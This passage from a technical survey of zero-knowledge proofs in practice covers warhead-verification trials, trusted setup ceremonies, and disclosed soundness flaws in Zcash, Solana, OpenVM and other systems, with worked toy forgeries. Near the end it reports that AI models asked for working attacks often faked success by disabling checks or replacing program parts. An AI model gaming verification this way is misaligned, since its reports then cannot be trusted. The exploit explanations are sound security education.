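In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of warheads, they used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium cover. They sent 14 MeV neutrons through each object from one direction, towards a row of seven detectors. For each pattern they added up ten measurements, with an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

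The test measured how far the seven counts were from the agreed total. The P-value is the probability that a matching object would produce a deviation at least as large.

| Object | P-value |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube added | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

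The matching object gave a flat result, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth was borderline. A rule that rejects anything with a P-value below 5% would catch it but also reject one genuine object in 20, while a 1% rule would let it pass. The team combined all ten measurements of each pattern into a single result, so none of these numbers is a detection rate. Estimating a rate would require many independent inspections of each fake.

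The hardest fake to detect had one material replaced with another, and a real cheat might likewise replace one uranium isotope with another. Glaser and colleagues note that neutrons at this energy split the weapon-usable isotope uranium-235 about as readily as the far more common uranium-238. They suggest adding detectors at the sides to pick up neutrons produced inside the warhead, and possibly using slower neutrons. The laboratory test did neither, and it used no nuclear material.

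Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a cheat would escape. Let $n$ be the number of objects, including the reference, and let $\beta$ be the chance that an object passes with the wrong preload. The best strategy they considered for the host succeeds with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19%, which they think may be low enough to deter cheating. Three independent inspections would reduce it to 0.7%. But repeating a physical measurement takes much longer than repeating a digital protocol. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, reviewers Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories expected each measurement of a real warhead to take tens of minutes to hours.

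### The reference warhead and the equipment

The Sandia reviewers objected mainly that the protocol shows only that objects are alike. If the reference is not a genuine warhead, every object could match it and still be an empty container. In their longer *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues conclude that the method "pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere."

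Glaser and colleagues propose that the inspector pick the reference at random from warheads on deployed missiles, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The reviewers agreed that this would add confidence, but saw no way to do without a trusted reference. Both sides would also have to guard the reference between inspections, because each inspection requires it. Later proposals have the same limitation. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) reports simulations of a method aimed at a warhead's nuclear material. This method also compares the object with a previously authenticated one.

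The reviewers also worried about honest mistakes. If a warhead is slightly out of position, the edges of its parts may show up in the counts, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors reveal the entire preload. Even errors too small to notice could add up to a leak over many inspections. Both groups suggest shuffling the detectors before counting, so that the inspector sees how far the counts vary but not where. Philippe, Barak and Glaser also suggest letting the host check the result before releasing it, but the reviewers warn that if the host can withhold results, the inspector's free choice loses much of its value.

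A tube of gel is easier to trust than a computer. The inspector can choose some detectors at random and take others home to test. After the inspection, pressure removes the bubbles in about ten minutes, and the inspector can expose the same detectors again to check that they work. But unlike a mathematical zero-knowledge proof, this protocol protects the secret only if the inspector does nothing except count bubbles, so the host has to prevent any other examination of the detectors, such as measuring the faint radioactivity that the preload leaves behind.

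The reviewers pointed out that deniability, a natural feature of interactive zero-knowledge proofs, is a drawback here because other countries may want evidence that the host and inspector did not invent the result together. A row of flat counts cannot provide that evidence. When the laboratory test came out in 2016, Princeton University (2016) listed three open questions: how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, how to keep preloaded detectors secret while the inspector still trusts them, and how to irradiate real warheads safely.

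## Trusted setup ceremonies in use

Groth16 relies on a reference string made from a secret random number $\tau$. Anyone who has $\tau$ could forge proofs, so users have to trust that nobody kept a copy. Projects try to earn that trust with a ceremony, in which several people build the string together so that no one ever holds the whole secret.

Some reference strings need no secret. *SoK*, a survey of more than 40 ceremonies by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, explains that if a system needs only two unrelated curve points, anyone can derive them from a public hash function. But the points $[\tau], [\tau^2], [\tau^3]$ and so on have to be related to one another, and the known ways of producing them start from the secret $\tau$.

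### What the secret's holder can do

The KZG polynomial commitment breaks if someone knows $\tau$. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced it in 2010, according to *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* (2020). It lets a prover commit to a polynomial of any length with one curve point, and later prove its value at any input with a second.

The squaring example used the polynomial $T(X) = 6 + 13X + 2X^2 + 16X^3$ modulo 17. The prover computes the commitment $[T(\tau)]$ from the reference string. To prove that $T(4) = 9$, the prover and verifier do the following.

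1. The prover divides $T(X) - 9$ by $X - 4$. Because $T(4)$ really is 9, there is no remainder, and the quotient is $q(X) = 5 + 15X + 16X^2$.
2. The prover computes $[q(\tau)]$ from the reference string and sends it.
3. The verifier uses a pairing to check that $q(\tau)(\tau - 4) = T(\tau) - 9$, without learning any of these numbers.

If the prover claims that $T(4) = 2$ instead, the division leaves a remainder, so there is no polynomial $q$ to use. But suppose the prover knows that $\tau = 7$. Then $T(\tau)$ is just the number 5, and the prover can divide numbers instead of polynomials. It needs $(5 - 2)/(7 - 4) = 1$, so it sends $[1]$ and the check passes. In general, someone who knows $\tau$ can open a commitment $C$ to any value $y$ at any point $z$ other than $\tau$ by sending

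$$\frac{1}{\tau - z}\,\bigl(C - [y]\bigr).$$

The forger doesn't even need to know the polynomial, because the formula uses only the published commitment.

The damage someone can do with the setup secret is limited to soundness. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. According to *The Design of the Ceremony*, written by the head of Electric Coin Company, the company behind Zcash, someone with the secret could create counterfeit coins but could not steal other people's coins or see their transactions. A deliberately malformed string could make proofs leak part of the witness, but provers can check the string's form before using it.

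### Building the string together

A coordinator publishes a starting string, for which the secret can simply be 1. Each participant then takes a turn.

1. The participant downloads the latest string and picks a random number $r$.
2. They multiply $[\tau]$ by $r$, $[\tau^2]$ by $r^2$, $[\tau^3]$ by $r^3$ and so on. This changes the secret to $r\tau$. If it was 7 and $r$ is 2, it is now 14, but the participant learns neither number.
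3. They publish the new string with a proof that they know $r$ and that it is not 0. Anyone can use pairings to check that each point in the string is the previous one multiplied by the same hidden number.
4. They destroy $r$, and the next participant begins.

The proof in step 3 stops a participant from discarding everyone else's work and publishing a string with a secret they chose themselves, say 5. To give the proof, they would have to know an $r$ for which $r\tau = 5$, which they could only know if they already knew $\tau$.

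The final secret is the product of all the participants' numbers. If just one of them picked a random number and destroyed it, the others cannot compute the product even if they collude. They may still bias the string slightly by trying many numbers and keeping the result they like best. In 2017 Bowe, Gabizon and Miers addressed this by multiplying in a final random number from a public source. Everyone knows this number, so it cannot replace an honest participant. Later work showed that a slight bias is harmless, so ceremonies can omit the public number.

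These steps make up the universal phase, whose string works for any circuit up to a certain size. Systems based on KZG need only this phase. Groth16 also needs a second phase for each circuit. In that phase, the coordinator combines the powers of $\tau$ according to the circuit's equations, and participants mix randomness into another secret number, $\delta$. Each phase needs at least one honest participant. Electric Coin Company's *Reinforcing the Security of the Sapling MPC* describes an independent analysis that found an attacker gains no advantage by controlling all but one participant in each phase.

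Projects can share the universal phase. Perpetual Powers of Tau, which stays open to new contributions, had received 80 by the time of Wang and colleagues' survey, and more than a dozen projects had started their own circuit-specific phases from the 54th. Its string works only on BN254, the curve behind the Ethereum Foundation's warning, and nobody has an efficient way to transfer it to another curve. No ceremony can make up for a weak curve, because anyone who can compute discrete logarithms on it can recover $\tau$ from the published $[\tau]$.

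### Zcash and Ethereum

Zcash held the first large ceremony in October 2016, with six participants in different places. They bought new computers, removed the wireless hardware, and never connected them to a network. They carried messages between these machines and the internet on write-once DVDs, which also preserved a record of everything that went in or out. Afterwards they destroyed the machines. One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, ran his computer in a box lined with tin foil while driving across British Columbia, then burned it with a propane torch. Another used the name John Dobbertin, and the public did not learn until 2022 that he was the whistleblower Edward Snowden (Fortune, 2022).

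The organisers of the Zcash ceremony kept the plans and software secret until it was over, but invited a journalist to watch at one station. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, she recounts that her phone began playing the audio of the participants' video call, although she had not joined it. An initial examination of the phone did not explain why. The computer scientist Bryan Ford told her that only the secret numbers should have needed protection, and that something was wrong if the organisers thought the ceremony had to be secret.

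Todd became one of the ceremony's sharpest critics. In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, he pointed out that all six participants ran the same software from the same DVD image. The image contained hundreds of megabytes of unaudited code, and the organisers had built it with a compiler released the day before. He concluded that the six were not independent and called the precautions "security theater".

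Suppose each participant's number has an even chance of leaking, independently of the others. The probability that all the numbers leak is 1 in 64 with six participants and below 1 in $10^{26}$ with 87. But if everyone runs the same program, and there is a 1% chance that it leaks the numbers, the risk is at least 1% however many people take part.

The 2016 protocol also required every participant to stay available throughout. Zcash's next ceremony used the protocol by Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, which lets people contribute once and leave. According to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*, the universal phase received 87 contributions and the circuit-specific phase more than 90. Participants used many kinds of hardware, and one, Filippo Valsorda, wrote his own version of the software. Two others took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to generate their random numbers.

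Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 was far larger because each contribution was small. It produced a string for KZG commitments to data that other systems post on the blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days. Anyone could take part in a web browser, and developers wrote about ten independent versions of the software. The foundation also set aside two weeks for 14 special contributions, whose sources of randomness included a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dog eating its dinner. These were meant to reduce the chance that one flaw had compromised every contribution.

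The costs per participant below come from Wang and colleagues.

| Ceremony | Contributions | Data per participant | Time per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash, 2016 | 6 | 7 GB | 2 days |
| Zcash, universal phase, 2017–18 | 87 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Zcash, circuit-specific phase, 2018 | over 90 | 741 MB | 40 minutes |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 80 | 97 GB | 24 hours |
| Ethereum, 2023 | 141,416 | 7 MB | 3 minutes |

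### The Zcash counterfeiting flaw

The best-known setup failure came from a flaw in the procedure, not from anyone keeping a secret. The 2016 ceremony correctly followed a 2014 paper by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza, but the paper called for computing more than it should have. NIST's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019) is the official record of the flaw.

In that proof system, the reference string has a point $[p_i]$ for each variable in the circuit. The prover multiplies the points for the secret variables by their values and adds them up, and the verifier adds the points for the public variables. The string was supposed to contain a second version of each secret variable's point, $[\alpha p_i]$, where $\alpha$ is another setup secret, to keep the prover from tampering with the public part. The prover must give matching sums in both versions, so it can use only variables whose points have both.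 The paper's instructions also produced second versions of the public variables' points, which no honest prover needs.

An attacker who has a valid proof for a public value of 5 can change it into a proof for 8 by subtracting $3[p_i]$ from the first sum and $3[\alpha p_i]$ from the second, so that the two sums still match. The verifier then adds $8[p_i]$ instead of $5[p_i]$, so the total is unchanged and every check passes. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, showed that one valid proof could be turned into a proof for any public input in this way. In Zcash, this would have allowed an attacker to create unlimited coins.

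Gabizon, who worked for the Zcash company, noticed the error on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that only four people knew of the flaw for the next eight months. They included the fix in an upgrade already planned for 28 October, which replaced the proof system and its reference string. They told two other affected cryptocurrencies in November and the public on 5 February 2019. Some smaller projects that used the same system still appeared vulnerable that day. The company saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but conceded that it could not be certain, because hidden transaction amounts make counterfeiting hard to detect.

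The dangerous points were in the ceremony's public transcript, so the company quietly removed it. But outsiders needed the transcript to check that the string in use was the one the six participants had made. The forum thread *Transcript from Sprout MPC Restored* explains that without it, someone who had hacked a company laptop could have substituted a string whose secret they knew. When people asked for the transcript, the company could not say why it was missing without revealing the flaw. After the repair, the company rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs.

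### Two systems that skipped a phase

In 2026, two small blockchain applications lost their funds because nobody had contributed to the circuit-specific phase. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* gives a first-hand account, since a member of the firm emptied one of the contracts to protect the money.

A Groth16 proof consists of three points that hide numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The verifier computes a point hiding a number $x$ from the public inputs, and uses pairings to check that

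$$ab = \alpha\beta + x\gamma + c\delta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are setup secrets. Both applications used snarkjs, a popular tool that initially sets $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 1. Each contribution to the circuit-specific phase multiplies $\delta$ by a random number. If there are no contributions, the check becomes $ab = \alpha\beta + x + c$. A forger can copy the points for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the public verification key, use them for $a$ and $b$, and negate the verifier's own point to get $c = -x$. This proves any claim whatsoever, without knowledge of a single secret.

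An attacker used this method on Veil, a private payment service, to make 29 false withdrawals in one transaction and take its entire balance of 2.9 ether, about $5,000. Two security researchers, working separately, withdrew more than 99.9% of the tokens held by the other application, a lottery called Foom, on two blockchains before a thief could. zkSecurity put the value at about $1.4 million, while Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* gives figures totaling about $2.2 million. A later search of many blockchains found no other contract with both the same fault and significant funds.

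Anyone could have found this fault by looking at the verification key, which contained the same point twice. Foom had been offering a reward for breaking its system since June 2025.

### What outsiders can check

A complete transcript lets anyone confirm that every update was well formed and that the final string includes every listed contribution. Participants can also check it for the hash of their own contribution. But they can't prove that they destroyed their secret numbers, because they might have copied them first. Zooko Wilcox, the head of the Zcash company, acknowledged that he and the other five participants could have staged the whole event and kept the secret. He trusted them not to, but said that people who didn't know them might want more safeguards.

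In an open ceremony, someone who takes part and destroys their own number doesn't have to trust any other participant, although they still have to trust their software and hardware. Everyone who comes later has to judge how likely it is that all the participants colluded or were hacked. The number of contributions is only a rough guide, since the Ethereum Foundation found that many came from linked accounts under one person's control. These repeats did no harm, but they mean that fewer than 141,416 people took part.

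Wang and colleagues also found that many projects had not kept their transcripts, and some had lost even the final string, so it is too late to check those ceremonies. All the ceremonies in their survey relied on a central coordinator, who could refuse contributions. *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (2022) describes how to avoid this by running the universal phase on a blockchain, where anyone who pays the transaction fee can contribute.

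Hash-based proof systems need no trusted setup, but their proofs are much longer. Wang and colleagues list two setup-free alternatives to KZG whose openings have a constant size, but the prover's work grows almost with the cube of the polynomial's length, whereas with KZG it grows in proportion to the length. Systems based on KZG need a secret, but one universal string serves many circuits, and a sceptic can add a contribution years later if the verifiers agree to adopt the new string.

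Counterfeiting is possible even without a setup secret. Zcash's newer Orchard system needs no ceremony, but *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* reports that a bug found in its circuit in 2026 allowed counterfeiting, and that there is no cryptographic way to tell whether anyone had used it.

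## Errors found in deployed proof systems

A soundness theorem applies to a protocol on paper. A working system also has a circuit that expresses the claim as equations, a compiler, a program that checks proofs, and an application that acts on the result. An error in any of these can let a false claim through, even if the theorem is correct and nobody knows a setup secret.

In *SoK: What Don't We Know?*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 flaws in SNARK systems from 2018 to 2024: 101 from security auditors' reports, 16 from public disclosures and 24 from the bug trackers of popular projects.

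| Where the flaw was | Broke soundness | Broke completeness | Broke secrecy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 94 | 5 | 0 | 99 |
| Programs that make and check proofs | 17 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Application around the proof | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Compiler | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 124 | 14 | 3 | 141 |

About 70% of the flaws were in circuits. Some 88% broke soundness, 10% completeness and 2% secrecy.

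These figures count published flaws and don't measure how often systems fail. Chaliasos and colleagues counted only serious flaws from the audits and left out setup ceremonies and ordinary programming errors. Many of the reports included no working attack, so some of the flaws may have been harmless in practice. The figures may understate the risk to secrecy, because several of the systems use SNARKs only to shorten computations and have no secret to leak. They probably understate the risk from compilers too. None of the six compiler flaws came from an audit, but *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs, seven affecting soundness, from tests of four toolchains for writing circuits.

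### A missing equation

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 were missing constraints, which means that the equations allow values the programmer meant to forbid. A small example is a circuit that should set $b = 1$ if $a = 0$, and $b = 0$ otherwise. Circuits can only add and multiply, so they cannot test directly whether a number is zero. Instead, the prover supplies a hint $h$, and the circuit imposes two equations:

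$$b = 1 - ah, \qquad ab = 0.$$

If $a$ is 0, the left equation forces $b = 1$. Otherwise, the right equation forces $b = 0$, and an honest prover satisfies the left one by setting $h = 1/a$. With arithmetic modulo 17 and $a = 5$, the hint $h$ is 7, because $5 \times 7 = 35$ leaves remainder 1.

Suppose the programmer forgets $ab = 0$. A cheating prover can keep $a = 5$ but choose $h = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the remaining equation holds. If $a$ is the difference between the code a user typed and the correct code, and $b = 1$ opens the account, any code will open it. An honest prover's software still computes $h = 7$ and $b = 0$, so ordinary tests don't catch the error. The proof system isn't at fault, since it correctly proves that the remaining equation holds.

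Errors in deployed proof systems are often simple. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. OpenVM stores the number −1 in an instruction as the 12-bit code 4,095, which its circuit splits into two parts as $255 + 15 \times 256$. The upper part, here 15, should be less than 16, but the circuit did not check this. A prover could use 31 instead and so replace 4,095 with 8,191 in the calculation.

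The counterfeiting bug in Zcash's Orchard system also came from a missing constraint. Orchard holds money as hidden notes. To spend a note, its owner publishes a nullifier, a number computed from the note and a secret key. The network rejects any nullifier that has already been published. The circuit has to check that the key belongs to the note, because a different key would give the same note a different nullifier.

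The circuit checks that a key matches a note by multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a number derived from the key and comparing the result with the note's address. According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit used several copies of the point and required them to equal one another, but not the real point. To illustrate with numbers modulo 17 instead of curve points, suppose the correct key is 3 and the real point is 4, so the address is $3 \times 4 = 12$. A cheat with the wrong key 5 can use 16 as the point, because $5 \times 16 = 80$ also leaves remainder 12. Each wrong key gives a new nullifier, so the cheat can spend the same note repeatedly.

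The bug was in Orchard from its launch in May 2022. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working for the Zcash organisation Shielded Labs, found it on 29 May 2026 using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a model released the day before. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* reports that he also wrote a complete attack, which produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The fix added a constraint tying the first copy to the real point.

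### Values left out of the hash

Some of the most serious errors in verifier programs come from the Fiat–Shamir transformation. If programmers omit from the hash a value that affects the verifier's checks, a prover can choose that value after learning the challenge, as in the forged Schnorr proof for the number 12. This is a coding error and is easy to repair, unlike the weakness in the method itself that the 2025 attack exploited.

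The security firm Trail of Bits named the error Frozen Heart. Its *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) covers faulty implementations of three proof systems and attributes the faults to poor documentation and guidance. Blockchains use Bulletproofs to show that a hidden amount is not negative, and programmers could make the mistake by following the original Bulletproofs paper. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2022-29566* (2022), the paper's hash leaves out some of the public values. The error stayed in the paper for more than four years. *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes how Trail of Bits later found it in Incognito Chain, a private payment system.

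Such errors continued to appear after they had been publicized. The Solana blockchain offers optional confidential transfers, which hide the amounts. In April 2025 a researcher showed that the verifier for these transfers left some components of the proof out of the hash. The program had already been audited, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*. While distributing a patch, engineers found a similar error elsewhere in the code and had to issue a second patch.

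In June 2025 a researcher at zkSecurity found another error. *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the faulty proof concerned transfer fees. A fee might be 1% of the transfer, with a maximum of 2 tokens. The sender proves that the hidden fee is either the right percentage or the maximum, without revealing which, since that would reveal something about the amount transferred. As in the proof that someone knows one of two discrete logarithms, the prover chooses one of the challenges itself. The programmers hadn't included that challenge in a later hash, which was probably easy to miss because challenges normally come from the verifier.

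The later hash produced a random number $w$, which the verifier used to combine several equations into one. Suppose two equations are wrong by $e_1$ and $e_2$. The verifier checks only that $e_1 + we_2 = 0$, which is safe if the prover had to choose both errors before learning $w$. But suppose the arithmetic is modulo 17, $w$ is 5 and $e_2$ is 3. A prover who can still adjust $e_1$ sets it to 2, and the total is 17, which equals 0. In Solana's verifier, the errors depended on the challenge missing from the hash, so a cheating prover could make them cancel. Adding one line of code fixed the bug.

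OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) then reported the same kind of omission in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The earlier sum-check example shows how such an attack can work. The true sum is 6, and the prover's first line, $4X + 1$, equals 13 at the challenge 3. In real systems, the prover saves space by sending only part of each line, here the constant term, and the verifier works out the slope from the claimed sum. If the hash doesn't include the claimed sum, a prover can cheat as follows.

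1. Send the constant term 2 instead of 1, and compute the challenge. Suppose it is 3 again.
2. Find the slope that makes the line pass through the true value 13 at this challenge. The slope is 15, because $2 + 15 \times 3 = 47$ leaves remainder 13.
3. Add the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 0 modulo 17, and claim that the sum is 2.

Every remaining claim is true, so the cheating prover can finish the protocol honestly and "prove" that the sum is 2. In the real systems, an attacker may have to solve for several missing values at once, but the equations are usually linear and easy to solve. OtterSec invited readers to use the flaws in two of the systems to forge a proof that they had a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem.

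OtterSec gives several reasons why the error recurs. Papers usually describe the interactive protocol, in which nothing needs hashing. Systems consist of modules, and the programmers of each may assume that another module does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave values out. Tests normally run an honest prover, which never exploits the omission.

### A flaw in an OpenVM library

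In July 2026 zkSecurity described a critical flaw in code that runs on OpenVM. A program can use OpenVM to prove that it has checked something, such as a Groth16 proof or a digital signature. These checks often require deciding whether a product of pairings equals 1. The program first calculates a number $f$, and the product is 1 exactly when $f^h = 1$ for a fixed, very large exponent $h$. Proving this calculation would take a lot of computation, so OpenVM's pairing library used a shortcut in which the prover supplies two hints, $c$ and $u$, and the library checks that $fu = c^\lambda$ for another fixed exponent $\lambda$.

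In a toy version modulo 17, $h = \lambda = 4$, and $f^4 = 1$ exactly when $f$ is a fourth power. The prover demonstrates this by supplying $u$ and $c$ such that $fu = c^4$. For $f = 16$, the prover can use $u = 1$ and $c = 2$, since $2^4 = 16$. The real shortcut needs the correction factor $u$ for technical reasons, but it is safe only if $u$ comes from a restricted set, here 1 and 16. With that restriction, $f = 3$ correctly fails, because neither $3$ nor $3 \times 16 = 14$ is a fourth power. If the prover can pick any $u$, however, choosing $u = 6$ gives $fu = 18 = 1$, so $f = 3$ passes with $c = 1$.

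Chaliasos and Pham (2026) explain in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the library rejected $c = 0$ but did not check $u$. A prover could make any false pairing equation pass by taking $c = 1$ and $u = 1/f$. The missing check would have taken little computation, since it only had to confirm that three of $u$'s six coefficients were 0.

OpenVM's pairing library had a flaw that made its code accept false pairings. The core proof system correctly proved that this code had run and accepted the pairing. Programs that used the library could therefore accept forged Groth16 proofs, KZG openings and signatures, but other programs were safe. The maintainers rated the flaw critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.7.

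An AI auditor called zkao, made by zkSecurity, found the flaw after scanning for more than nine and a half hours, and people then confirmed that it was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham had earlier scanned the same code with general-purpose models, which labelled several findings critical or high severity, but none of those findings was exploitable. Asking a model for a working attack didn't reliably show whether a finding was exploitable, because models often made attacks appear to work by disabling checks or replacing parts of the program.

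Severity ratings are also unreliable. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report seven confirmed bugs in a cryptography library by the internet company Cloudflare. The AI's severity rating matched Cloudflare's for only two of them. Two of the seven bugs let a prover forge a proof that two discrete logarithms are equal. The AI rated both "high", while Cloudflare rated them "low".

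### Why a forgery may leave no trace

Exploiting an ordinary accounting error usually leaves evidence in the books, but in Orchard the zero-knowledge property that protects customers' privacy also hides counterfeiting. A counterfeiter's false values satisfy the circuit's equations, so they are a valid witness, and the proof doesn't reveal which witness the prover used. The counterfeiter's nullifiers also look like honest ones.

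Zcash can still count the coins entering and leaving a hidden pool, and its turnstile rule prevents more from leaving than went in. If users deposit 100 coins and a counterfeiter creates 20 more inside the pool, only 100 of the 120 can leave. The counterfeiter cannot increase Zcash's total supply, but may withdraw the fake coins first and leave honest users with 20 coins they cannot withdraw. Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* puts the amount in Orchard, one of these pools, at roughly 4.5 million coins, about 27% of the supply.

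In July 2026 Zcash opened Ironwood, a pool to replace Orchard. Zcash's documentation states that no more money can enter Orchard and that its balance cannot go negative. If withdrawals empty Orchard while users still hold notes, any counterfeiting will be obvious. But if some owners have lost their keys and never withdraw, counterfeit coins could be withdrawn in place of theirs without anyone noticing. Shielded Labs thinks it unlikely that anyone exploited the bug earlier, mainly because expert reviewers had missed it for years, which is a reasonable argument but does not rest on measurement.

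Forgery is easier to notice when somebody can see the hidden values. In Solana's confidential transfers, the recipient and an authority can decrypt the fee, so zkSecurity thinks any misuse of the June flaw would have been detectable. If all the data is public, anyone can find a false result by repeating the computation.

Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system when they published their survey in 2024. The theft from Veil in 2026 exploited an unfinished setup. Reports of flaws in circuits and verifiers mostly describe what attackers could have done.

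| Flaw | What was possible | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Incognito Chain | Minting tokens and stealing users' funds | Trail of Bits describes only a possible theft |
| Solana, April 2025 | Minting tokens or withdrawing from any account | No known attack |
| Solana, June 2025 | Minting tokens or draining confidential balances | No known attack, but engineers switched the feature off |
| Zcash's Orchard | Spending a note repeatedly, and sometimes stealing another user's | No evidence of an attack, but the price fell 31% after the disclosure |
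| OpenVM's pairing library | Forging proofs and signatures that programs check with it | Chaliasos and Pham report no attack |

The Zcash price comes from The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*. Little was at stake on Solana because hardly anyone used confidential transfers. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the June flaw explains that the issuers of several large stablecoins had prepared for the feature but had not made it available to users.

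### Audits and deliberate cheating

Most of the flaws in the 2024 survey came from audit reports, but audits also miss serious flaws, such as the first Solana bug and the one in Orchard. After the second Solana bug, auditors examined the code again for a month. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) reports no findings of high or medium severity, which is encouraging but does not rule out such flaws.

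Chaliasos and colleagues found that auditors had used specialised tools in only 5 of the 75 audits that turned up SNARK flaws. Newer tools imitate a cheating prover by changing values in the witness and checking whether the circuit still accepts. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) combined this with tests of equivalent programs and found eleven bugs in three of the six zkVMs tested. One of the bugs, in a zkVM that had already been audited, earned a $50,000 reward.

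Random changes to a witness with millions of values rarely alter the ones that would expose a bug. Wen and colleagues therefore listed 60 conditions that every circuit for a common type of processor must enforce, such as the correct result of division by zero. Their tool, BEAK, tries to break each condition at the step where it applies. BEAK found 25 of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, while Arguzz found 5. BEAK also found 14 new bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Because it missed 12 of the known bugs, passing such a test is still weak evidence of soundness.

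### Several provers

An application can also require proofs from two or more different systems and accept a claim only if they agree. As with the participants in a setup ceremony, this greatly reduces the risk of accepting a false claim if the systems fail independently. Chaliasos and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are experimenting with this. But one faulty system can stop the application, so somebody has to settle disagreements.

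This defence rests mostly on that argument, and OtterSec's findings weaken it. Six teams building six systems all made the same kind of mistake, so separate code does not guarantee independent errors. An attacker would still have to forge the same false claim in every system, which is harder than forging it in one.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is an attempt to rule out errors by having a computer check a mathematical proof about the code. After the Orchard repair, zkSecurity used the proof checker Lean to show that the equations of the whole Orchard circuit enforce Zcash's rules. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) describes this proof as the main result of its one-week review. The proof is much stronger evidence than a set of tests because it covers every possible witness.

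But Lean checked a translation of the circuit, not the Rust code that Zcash runs. People and AI models translated it by hand, and no program confirmed that the two versions match. Some of the detailed specifications that Lean used were neither written nor reviewed by a person. The review found a mismatch in one hash circuit, which fails to fix part of its output if the message is empty. This made the soundness proof impossible, so the AI-generated translation required messages to contain at least one piece. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the flaw doesn't affect it, but anyone reading only the Lean proof would not know that the original circuit accepts empty messages.

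Work on zkVMs has a similar gap. Nethermind's *Towards formal verification of the first RISC-V zkVM* describes proofs about RISC Zero's circuits at an intermediate stage of compilation, not in their final form. A proof about a circuit also doesn't cover whether the verifier hashes the right values, so it would not have caught Frozen Heart or the Solana bugs. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest formally verifying the verifiers as well, which may be easier because they are much smaller programs. For Orchard, zkSecurity reviewed the verifier by hand and is now working on a version of the Lean proof that a computer can match to the real circuit.

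## Google's proof that it held secret quantum circuits

In March 2026 a team led by Google Quantum AI, Google's quantum computing group, announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures used by Bitcoin and Ethereum with fewer computing resources than previously known. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the resources the attack would need, but the team published a zero-knowledge proof in place of the circuits that would carry it out. As far as the team knew, earlier researchers had tried such proofs only on security flaws that were already public.

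Google's researchers had previously published such work in full, including their methods for breaking the RSA cryptosystem. This time they argued that a detailed blueprint might help attackers, because elliptic-curve cryptography is so hard to replace. Keeping quiet was also risky, since people who overestimated the resources an attack requires might put off replacing that cryptography. If the researchers had published only their figures, the public would have had to take Google's word for them. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported claims like these can themselves harm a cryptocurrency, because its value depends partly on public confidence. They had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs in the same way.

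### One addition and the whole attack

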